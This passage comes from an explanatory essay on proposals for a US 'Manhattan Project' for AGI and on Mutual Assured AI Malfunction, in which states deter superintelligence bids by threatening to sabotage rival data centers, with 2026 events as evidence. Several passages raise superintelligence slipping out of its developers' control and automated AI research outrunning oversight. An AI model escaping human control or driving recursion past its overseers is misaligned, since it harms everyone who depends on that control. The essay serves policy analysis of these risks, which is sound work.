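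He doesn't think this has to mean nationalization, though it might. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture in which the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. To avoid repeating that, he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. His plan would leave more in private hands than the US allows with nuclear weapons, where companies make components but may never possess a finished weapon.

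Aschenbrenner gives four main reasons for putting the government in charge, and he thinks one of them, the need for security, would be enough on its own. He doubts that any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights if it made that its top priority. The government could vet and monitor the researchers, limit their freedom to leave and guard the data centers. Without such measures, he argues, theft would make both the American lead and any safety precautions worthless.

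Aschenbrenner also wants superintelligence to be under a lawful chain of command. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon in existence at first, and democracies long ago decided that elected governments should control the military. He warns that a chief executive whose AI had replaced most of the company's staff could attempt a coup without any employee's help. He would rather trust the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, since these have long restrained American governments.

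However, the technology may remove some of those restraints. A general's refusal to follow orders matters because a president needs soldiers, but the robot armies Aschenbrenner fears would never refuse. He shows why a company shouldn't control superintelligence, but not that the government's existing checks would be enough, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like.

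The third reason concerns safety decisions under pressure. He imagines officials deciding from ambiguous test results whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as a report arrives that China has stolen the weights. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a situation that changes every week. Merging the labs would also end the competition among American labs that makes it hard to pause.

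Finally, he thinks only a government could stabilize the international situation. It would have to protect the data centers from attack, harden infrastructure against new kinds of hacking, and stop terrorists and hostile states from building superintelligence. For allies, he suggests something like the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other. He would offer other countries a deal much like the one he proposes for Beijing, if they give up their own superintelligence projects.

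Like Aschenbrenner's plan, the commission's proposal would have the US race to AGI, but it includes almost none of the measures that are supposed to make the race safer. It would pay several companies to go faster without merging them, so each would still compete with American rivals. It includes no vetting of researchers, no protection for model weights and no official with the power to order a pause. The secretary of defense would decide whose orders came first, but the text doesn't give the government control over what the companies build.

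Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project will happen whether or not anyone wants it. The distinction is hard to maintain, because the same chapter calls the project the only sane option and argues that starting early is better than starting late. Most of his case for starting early depends on the prediction that the government will step in. If that is certain, the government may as well have two years to improve security and learn the subject. Otherwise, urging it to prepare could help start the project.

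Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy with AGI, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. An American committee then ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that the government would handle the safety decisions competently, but he thinks startups would do worse.

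### Why rivals might not let it finish

Hendrycks and colleagues call such a project the "monopoly strategy" and criticize the commission by name. They picture the government using the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, to channel chips into a compound in the American desert. Satellites could easily find the compound, and an enemy could attack it. A large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would try to stop the project rather than wait for the United States either to lose control of superintelligence or to win and dictate terms. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would have the means to do so, from hacking to missiles.

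*Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes the idea of a desert compound built to secure a strategic monopoly, but the commission's text mentions neither the compound nor the monopoly. The criticism fits Aschenbrenner better, since he wants a secure site and ends his chapter with "See you in the desert, friends." Under the commission's plan, the work could stay in company data centers across the country, which would make it harder to destroy in one attack but also harder to guard against spies. The paper's deeper objection, that China would notice the project, applies to both plans, because Beijing would learn of a program that Congress had publicly funded to win a race even without satellite images.

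The point about Chinese researchers also complicates Aschenbrenner's plan, which calls for extreme vetting and constant monitoring. Excluding Chinese nationals would deprive the project of many of its best people, some of whom might take their knowledge to China. But admitting them would mean screening many people whose relatives the Chinese government could threaten. The Manhattan Project also depended on foreign-born scientists, but many of them had fled the enemy governments they were working to defeat.

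Hendrycks and colleagues also diagram the possible outcomes of a superintelligence project. These depend on whether the project outpaces China, whether rivals sabotage it, whether the United States keeps control of the intelligence recursion, and whether it obtains superintelligence or a decisive weapon. In the example they describe, the United States outpaces China, escapes sabotage and keeps control, but obtains neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

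They say the typical outcome of such a project is extreme escalation and the worst foreseeable outcome is "omnicide", the death of everyone. Supporters of a race tend to conflate getting ahead, keeping control and gaining a decisive advantage. The diagram is useful because it shows that a project could get ahead but lose control, or keep control without gaining a decisive advantage. But it doesn't show how likely each path is, so calling escalation "typical" is a judgment about how Beijing would behave. Someone who thought China would only protest could accept the same diagram and still favor the project.

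History offers some support for each side. Hendrycks's group notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Governments evidently consider attacking a rival's breakthrough project. But neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear weapons.

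### Whether the project could be secured

A government project would need to keep its AI from being stolen or sabotaged. In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the government on AI risk, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report on whether it could. They concluded that the leading AI data centers were vulnerable to theft of the models and to cheap sabotage that could shut down a site for months. Many critical components come from China, so an attacker might have tampered with them before delivery, and Beijing could delay replacements.

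Their most troubling conclusion for a crash program is that companies were spending huge sums on sites that might be impossible to refit later to the standard required against a determined state. If the government took over such sites in 2027, as Aschenbrenner predicts, it would inherit their weaknesses. If it built secure sites from scratch, China would catch up while it waited for them. This strengthens his argument for starting on security early, but it undermines any plan to gain a lead first and secure it afterward.

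To the Harris brothers, securing a project also means controlling the AI and the people who run it. Physical security and staff vetting do little against an AI that its developers can't control, or against an official who wants to use it to seize power. Secrecy can make the danger from officials worse, because restrictions that keep spies out also leave fewer people able to notice misconduct. Senate confirmation, which Aschenbrenner suggests, would help in choosing leaders but not in monitoring them once in office.

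### What Washington has done since

The government has since worked more closely with the AI companies without adopting the commission's goal. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for military and security uses of advanced AI. These are contracts with industry, as Kuiken wanted, but they pay for the use of AI, and their combined ceiling of $800 million is small compared with the cost of a leading lab's computers.

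The Genesis Mission has a stronger claim to the name, because the executive order that launched it compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. President Trump signed the order on November 24, 2025. It requires the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific AI models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department also had to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and advanced materials, and aim for a first demonstration within 270 days.

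Some of these laboratories grew out of the original Manhattan Project, and AI companies have agreed to take part in Genesis. But the order is meant to speed up science, not to acquire AGI, and it doesn't merge the companies or put the government in charge of their most advanced models. If the government later wanted a project like Aschenbrenner's, it could start with some computers, secure sites and working relationships from Genesis.

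The commission soon turned to other priorities. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a single federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The major technology program it proposed that year was for quantum computing and related fields, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

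By November 2026 Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair, according to the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Both men had defended the AGI program, but Radio Free Asia's summary of the commission's 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), lists no such program. The commissioners want independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes, such as running critical infrastructure. They also want companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't use up manufacturing capacity America needs.

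| | Is AGI the goal? | Who does the work | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCC, 2024 | Yes | Several private companies | Pays and gives their orders priority |
| Aschenbrenner's prediction | Yes, then superintelligence | Merged labs at a secure site | Commands the project |
| Pentagon contracts, 2025 | No | Four AI companies | Customer |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | No | National laboratories with companies | Runs a platform for science |
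| USCC, 2026 | No program listed | Private companies | Screens Chinese models, limits chip exports |

None of the government programs in this table is a Manhattan Project for AGI in the commission's sense, and none comes close to the one Aschenbrenner predicted. His prediction could still come true, since he gave the government until 2028. But some in Congress favor a different approach. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with China's on price and performance, and the first heading in its list of recommendations is "Build the American Alternative". Chinese labs could download such a model too, so a program to build one would be nearly the opposite of a project that keeps its weights secret.

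## How the threat of sabotage is meant to stop a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to interfere with a project like Aschenbrenner's before the United States can finish it. They think the threat of sabotage could also stop the project from starting, because a government that foresees sabotage has much less to gain from a bid for dominance. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They call an act meant to disable a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

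### From an intelligence recursion to restraint

The argument starts with a state that is close to an intelligence recursion, which the authors assume could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that AI companies are planning for this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one once AI systems help make smarter AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments can't stake their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

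The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state with superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the technology, and everybody's security if it loses control. This assumes that no promise of good behavior would reassure a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs would do little to reassure Beijing.

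Loss of control gives friendly countries a reason to worry too. Even an ally that fully trusted US intentions could be in danger from an American AI that nobody could control.

The dilemma leaves out a harmless outcome shown in the paper's diagram, in which the state keeps control but gains no decisive advantage. But a rival has to decide whether to act before anyone knows the result, because if it waited for proof of danger, it might no longer be able to act.

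Rivals also need the means to act, so the argument assumes that disabling a leading AI project takes far fewer resources than protecting it. Finally, the state must believe that its rivals can see what it is doing and would be willing to stop it, and it must respond by giving up the attempt rather than hiding the project or rushing to finish it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff, called "Threat of Sabotage", in which stability depends on two of these conditions, that each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to disrupt it.

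The authors apply the argument to both sides in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed they published alongside the paper in March 2025. If Beijing got close to superintelligence first, they write, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond to an American project in the same way, and they add that Putin has little chance of getting the technology first. Russia could therefore help enforce the standoff while giving up almost nothing.

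### The escalation ladder

The authors describe a five-rung escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts in order of severity. They borrow the idea from nuclear strategy.

| Rung | What a state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Secretly learns what its rival is building and how far along it is |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly makes the project slower or less successful |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts the project by hacking, in a way the rival will notice |
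| Physical strike | Damages or destroys data centers or related facilities |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI |

All the other rungs depend on espionage, because a state has to know which project threatens it before it can decide how to respond. The authors' precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program and was discovered in 2010. They treat missile strikes as a last resort that will probably be unnecessary. They want states to get better at disabling AI projects by hacking, so that no leader feels forced to choose between a missile and doing nothing.

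The ladder lets a state start with mild measures and show that it is willing to take harsher ones. It is also supposed to prevent misunderstandings. A government that knows the order of the rungs can recognize a cyberattack on its AI project as a warning about that project, and is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war.

However, a state could use the same tactics to win the race itself, rather than to keep anyone from winning, as MAIM intends. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a scenario that national security professionals considered a very real possibility. China notices that an American lab is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, quietly sabotages the lab, and has its own companies finish building the system. The victim would have trouble telling which goal the attacker had, at least at first,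 because both plans begin with espionage and covert sabotage.

### Why large data centers are hard to protect

MAIM would fail if a state could put its AI project beyond the reach of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this impractical for the foreseeable future. No defense can reliably protect a large above-ground building from the most advanced missiles, so the obvious alternative is to bury the computers.

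They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary site takes 18 months, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. That delay of at least three years is longer than the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for. The project would also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would otherwise have been spent on chips.

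Heat is another obstacle, because AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling the small bunkers that exist today. Engineers would also struggle to replace the chips when better ones came out. An underground site would still be vulnerable to employees working for a foreign government and to hackers who get in through the software. Rivals could also sabotage the site during the years of construction.

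Hendrycks and Khoja also think a powerful state could block the supply chain for advanced chips for months or years. Protection is still possible, but they argue that a state defending against all these dangers would spend so much time and money that it would fall behind in the race it was trying to win. This argument is persuasive as long as the race is close. A state with a very long lead, or one that had started building secure sites years earlier, would face a much easier choice.

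The best public evidence on existing sites comes from Harris and Harris, who inspected a large technology company's data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. The group identified an attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and could disable a $2 billion site. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, partly because some important components have waiting lists of several years.

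Such an attack may already have been tried. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers learned of an attempt on a similar site that would have shut it down for months if it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that the report's claims about weak security at the company appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw a bad mismatch between Chinese attackers and the American AI companies defending themselves.

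The cost comparison could change. In the same investigation, one of the operators said that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. An enormous gap between the cost of attack and the cost of defense may therefore reflect neglect more than any inherent difficulty of defense. Withstanding the best-equipped states is much harder, and it may be impossible to refit existing sites for it.

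RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about sites that run finished AI models rather than train new ones. It argues that developers could build highly secure sites of this kind now with proven technology. But these sites would have fixed software, few outside connections and strict limits on physical access. An intelligence recursion would fit poorly there, because its purpose is to keep replacing the software with something better.

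### The strikes in the Gulf

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which struck back at American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. On March 1 Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business that many websites and government offices depend on. A drone that came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it too. AWS confirmed the damage the next day, Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data center.

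Cloud companies spread each region's computers over several separate locations, called availability zones, so that customers can keep working when one fails. Despite this precaution, Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline in April when a second zone failed. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS said on September 15 it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had claimed in July that its cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) offers no evidence beyond Iran's claim.

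Iran also threatened a $30 billion data center in the UAE that is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of huge AI sites. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that the strike never came. The threat was the closest the war came to the situation Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the target was built for advanced AI. But Iran made it as part of a war that had already begun, not to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence.

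The attacks confirm that a much less powerful country can disable modern data centers for months with fairly cheap weapons. They are weaker evidence that China could do the same to an American AI project. The Gulf is within easy reach of Iranian drones, while most American AI data centers are an ocean away from China. Iran was also under attack already, so it had less reason than China would to fear starting a war.

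Most AWS customers in the two countries had moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent. An AI project with spare computers and a second copy of its weights could try to do the same. To stop it, a rival would have to hit several sites or attack again whenever the project recovered. Stopping the project would be easier if it needed one enormous cluster, as Aschenbrenner expects it will. West Point's Modern War Institute predicts that such campuses will become high-value strategic targets.

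### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM echoes MAD, mutual assured destruction. Under MAD, a nuclear power threatens to destroy its enemy after an attack, which strategists call "deterrence by punishment". MAIM is a form of "deterrence by denial", because a state threatens to stop its rival's project from ever finishing.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When does the deterring state act? | After an attack | Before the rival's project finishes |
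| What does it threaten to destroy? | The attacker's country | The AI project |
| What must it know? | Who attacked | What its rival is building |
| Must its weapons survive a first strike? | Yes | No, because it acts first |

A country can't retaliate for a nuclear attack unless it knows who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because developers who expect sabotage have a reason to hold back even if they could never identify the saboteur. Anonymity may even make the threat more believable, because a state that thinks nobody will trace an attack has less to fear from carrying it out.

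But secrecy can also weaken deterrence. If engineers mistake sabotage for an ordinary technical failure, the attack delays their project, but their government learns nothing from it. If they do suspect sabotage, they may blame the wrong country. Deterrence therefore requires the target to know that rivals are willing and able to sabotage its project, even if it can't prove who was behind any particular attack.

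Harris and Harris accept that no data center can be impenetrable, but recommend enough security that the United States could identify an attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate. If the prospect of retaliation deterred saboteurs, it would remove the threat that MAIM relies on to discourage the American project.

MAD also requires weapons that can survive a surprise attack. MAIM instead requires early warning, because the saboteur has to act before its rival has a superintelligence to use against it. The authors' op-ed notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years, until the Soviet Union built its own. Stable nuclear deterrence developed only after both countries had the bomb, but MAIM has to work before anyone has superintelligence, so a rival that discovered the project too late could not stop it.

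Another difference is how much the threatened state stands to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values dominance at 100, must spend 20 on the attempt, and has a 60% chance of success if nobody interferes. On average, the attempt gains it 60 − 20, or 40. If rivals disable four out of five such projects, the chance of success falls to 12% and the attempt loses 8 on average. The state then does better to hold back, even though nobody has threatened to punish it.

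Now suppose the state values dominance at 1,000. At a 12% chance of success, the attempt still gains 100 on average, and rivals would have to disable more than 29 out of 30 such projects to make it unprofitable. The authors describe dominance as power over every other state, which suggests the higher value. Sabotage would therefore have to be almost certain to succeed for denial to work on its own. The upper rungs of the ladder and the danger of losing control give the state further reasons to hold back, if it takes them seriously.

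Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAD to remain in place alongside MAIM, with nuclear weapons giving both sides a reason to keep a conflict over AI from growing. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for decades, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify.

They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, which they called "ongoing" in September 2025. Those efforts are a good example of a state acting against a dangerous project before it is finished, but they are less reassuring about escalation. Within six months, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iranian drones were hitting data centers.

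### Keeping the standoff stable

The temptation to sabotage could lead to panic if left unchecked, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to control it. Most of these measures have Cold War precedents.

The most counterintuitive proposal is that states should agree not to fortify their largest AI data centers. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defenses against each other's missiles. A country with effective missile defenses could attack without fear of retaliation, so each agreed to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly worry that even a rumor of a fortified AI project could persuade rivals that they had to act at once.

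Protecting AI projects against hackers could be just as destabilizing as fortifying them physically. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. Without milder options, a worried government would have to choose between accepting defeat and bombing a nuclear power.

This is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the same strategy, which asks developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence. Measures that keep terrorists from copying the weights would also hinder Chinese hackers. A state could in principle protect the weights from theft while leaving the data center open to disruption, but many defenses guard against both. An agreement would have to specify which defenses it allowed, which would be harder than limiting interceptors and radars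 built for a single purpose, as the 1972 treaty did.

The authors also want AI powers to agree on the order of the rungs and make it common knowledge that they are willing to use them. Each government would have to know that the others were prepared to sabotage a bid for dominance, and know that the others were aware it knew. The authors would also keep AI chips away from rogue states and extremists, because a warning has little effect on a group that is indifferent to its own survival.

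Another proposal is to put large data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Remote sites may also make a strike more likely, because a government might be willing to bomb a building in the desert when it would hesitate to bomb a suburb. This has some benefit for MAIM, since the threat deters only if the target believes it.

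Distance helps less if a datacenter also runs everyday services. The Gulf strikes destroyed data belonging to customers who had no part in the war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep dangerous AI projects separate from services such as consumer chatbots, so that nobody attacks the wrong place. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because satellites can locate a datacenter but can't show what its computers are doing, and the same kinds of chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon.

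For that reason the authors want rivals to let each other inspect their AI projects. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not preparing an attack. For AI, they suggest having AI systems examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was breaking the rules. A human inspector might remember trade or military secrets, but an AI could retain only its verdict. The authors admit that this is speculative. It would also require both sides to trust the inspecting AI.

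The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states a reason to accept inspections, because proving that a data center is harmless protects it from attack. The treaties the authors cite show that rivals can make such bargains, but also that the bargains can end. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

### A description and a set of recommendations

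In the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers, but they are more cautious elsewhere. The paper's Q&A says the dynamic "may soon exist", and the op-ed says that "we may soon enter" it and that its authors expect it to become the default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more tentative still, saying only that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default".

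These statements are partly about different things. The vulnerability already exists, as both the Gladstone investigation and the Gulf strikes indicate. But the authors themselves say a standoff also requires states to collectively recognize the situation they are in, and there is little public evidence that they do. Kyle Chan's testimony that policymakers in Beijing were not aiming for AGI suggests that they may not regard an American bid for it as a mortal threat. If so, China could sabotage such a project but does not yet have the motive that MAIM assumes.

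Hendrycks and Khoja separate the description from the advice more clearly. They call the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments spy on and sabotage one another without agreed limits. They think the race for superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone follows their recommendations. The recommendations are meant to turn it into a more stable form of deterrence. A reader could therefore accept that governments will be tempted to sabotage one another's AI projects but doubt that an agreed escalation ladder or a ban on fortification would help. A reader could also favor inspections and putting data centers in remote places while doubting that any government would attack.

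The authors deny that they are advocating attacks on data centers. But in the op-ed they say the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation, and they call for more surveillance of such projects and a greater capacity for cyberattack. They are recommending that the United States prepare an attack and threaten to use it, and the threat works only if other governments believe that Washington would carry it out. The op-ed focuses on what America should threaten to do to others, but the paper's argument also requires Washington to accept the same threat against its own companies. It would probably be much harder to persuade Congress to accept that.

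## Objections to deterrence by sabotage, and the replies

Most of MAIM's published critics accept its starting point, that a great power would not sit idle while a rival built superintelligence. They doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter the rival, and some think the threat would make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answered them in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits and his Center for AI Safety funds. The magazine had published one of the main critiques a month earlier.

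### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state with a poor view of its rival's progress may miss a real breakthrough until it is too late to respond, or may mistake ordinary activity for a bid for dominance. In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

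Chips and data centers are fairly easy to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1, the model that startled American officials in January 2025, cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too short for spies to report, and that a rival has to watch many labs, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying to monitor a lab also looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so each side will hide more and may spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

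False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if Chinese analysts usually judged each lab correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China watches 12 American labs, one of which is attempting an intelligence recursion. If its analysts recognize a real attempt 90% of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent lab 10% of the time, they will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.1 false ones.

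Arnold fears that this uncertainty could reinforce itself. If each government thinks the other may be about to attack its AI projects, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that any race for superintelligence would have these problems, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce them. They also expect intelligence agencies to watch closely, because spying on a rival's technology is already their job.

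This only partly answers Arnold. Poor visibility makes any race more dangerous, but sabotage can't work unless a state knows when to act and against which project. The escalation ladder is a better answer to false alarms than inspections that nobody has yet agreed to, because a state that begins with espionage or minor interference has time to discover its mistake before anyone dies. But the ladder doesn't help if the state never notices the breakthrough.

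DeepSeek is also weaker evidence than Arnold suggests. R1 showed that a lagging country could catch up cheaply, but it didn't put China in a position to dominate anyone. A recursion in which thousands of AIs do AI research would need far more computing power than R1 did and be harder to hide, although its purpose might still be unclear from outside.

### Where to draw the red line

David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives his own views. He does not oppose force on principle, and his essay opens with a 2023 proposal by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centers. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and thinks MAIM has the most trouble with those about the red line. A rival must be unable to reach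 its goal without crossing the line, others must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line for sabotage at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that recursive self-improvement might outrun any response. A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack ("salami slicing"). It might approach the line this way by accident, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model more capable with further training and better tools.

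Abecassis also thinks the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks the state would have to threaten other assets instead, perhaps ones unrelated to AI, and governments have good reason to resist such blackmail.

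Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But they agree that "AGI" is too vague a threshold. When Kevin Frazier suggested in a Lawfare interview that superintelligent ability in hacking or in making biological weapons would be enough to trigger sabotage, Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

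The reply on timing is reasonable, but a rival would not have the whole recursion to act, because it would first have to notice what was happening, persuade its leaders and prepare an attack. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Oscar Delaney points out that MAIM depends on AI progressing at a moderate speed. China may notice too late if progress is too fast, but if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, so China would have no reason to sabotage anything. Delaney thinks a recursion of months to years would probably leave enough time.

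The defense of ambiguity is less convincing. A government that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile, but when a company automates its research a little more each month, the company and its government may both be unaware that it is nearing another country's limit.

### The red line in 2026

Events in 2026 showed how gradual the approach to that limit could be. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

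The estimate uses a scale from AL0, work done without AI, to AL5, work AI does entirely by itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that at AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but did none of it fully autonomously.

On a literal reading, then, Anthropic had not begun to cross the red line. Yet the share of work that Claude led had risen more than 26-fold in six months. A company could also stay below the line indefinitely by requiring a person to approve each result, even if that person approved everything within seconds and barely slowed the research.

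A limit based on speed would come closer to what rivals fear. If AI did its share of the work instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace, the work left to people would determine how fast the project moves.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times the human pace |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The table simplifies real research, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, and experiments take time to run on chips. But it gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support, since most of the acceleration comes close to full automation, which would be very different from what Anthropic had in August. It also supports Abecassis, because a lab that has automated 90% of its work may look much like one that has automated 99% from outside, even though the second could be moving ten times as fast.

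Even people with much better information than a foreign spy disagree about how much AI is now speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Both estimates could be right, because researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for chips.

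A foreign intelligence service would also need extensive access inside Anthropic to repeat the company's measurement. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate copies of Claude graded the level of automation.

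But Anthropic published the result, and IT之家 reported it in Chinese within a day. Rivals can currently learn more from such openness than Arnold's account suggests. The threat of sabotage could end this openness, because a company would be foolish to announce that it had automated 95% of its research if doing so might provoke an attack.

The pace in 2026 fits the claim that rivals would have months. If the share of work that Claude leads followed an S-shaped curve from 1% in February through 26% in August, it would pass 90% around February 2027. Two data points are too few for a forecast, and AI-led work is not fully autonomous work. Still, the whole change could take about a year, and for much of that time it would look like ordinary improvement in a company's tools.

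Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits. A limit on computing power would be especially useful in Anthropic's most extreme scenario for a recursion, in which, The Decoder reported, computing power is the only limit on progress. But it would also restrict ordinary AI. Abecassis accepts delaying some of AI's benefits, but Hendrycks's group wants countries to keep competing in AI.

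### Whether losing a project is punishment enough

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat would work even if both sides knew exactly where the line was. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage the program, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

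Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually cause only delay. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the standard example of successful sabotage, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Teams playing the United States and China in tabletop exercises often sabotage each other's projects, but Abecassis had only seen this slow both sides' AI development, not stop it.

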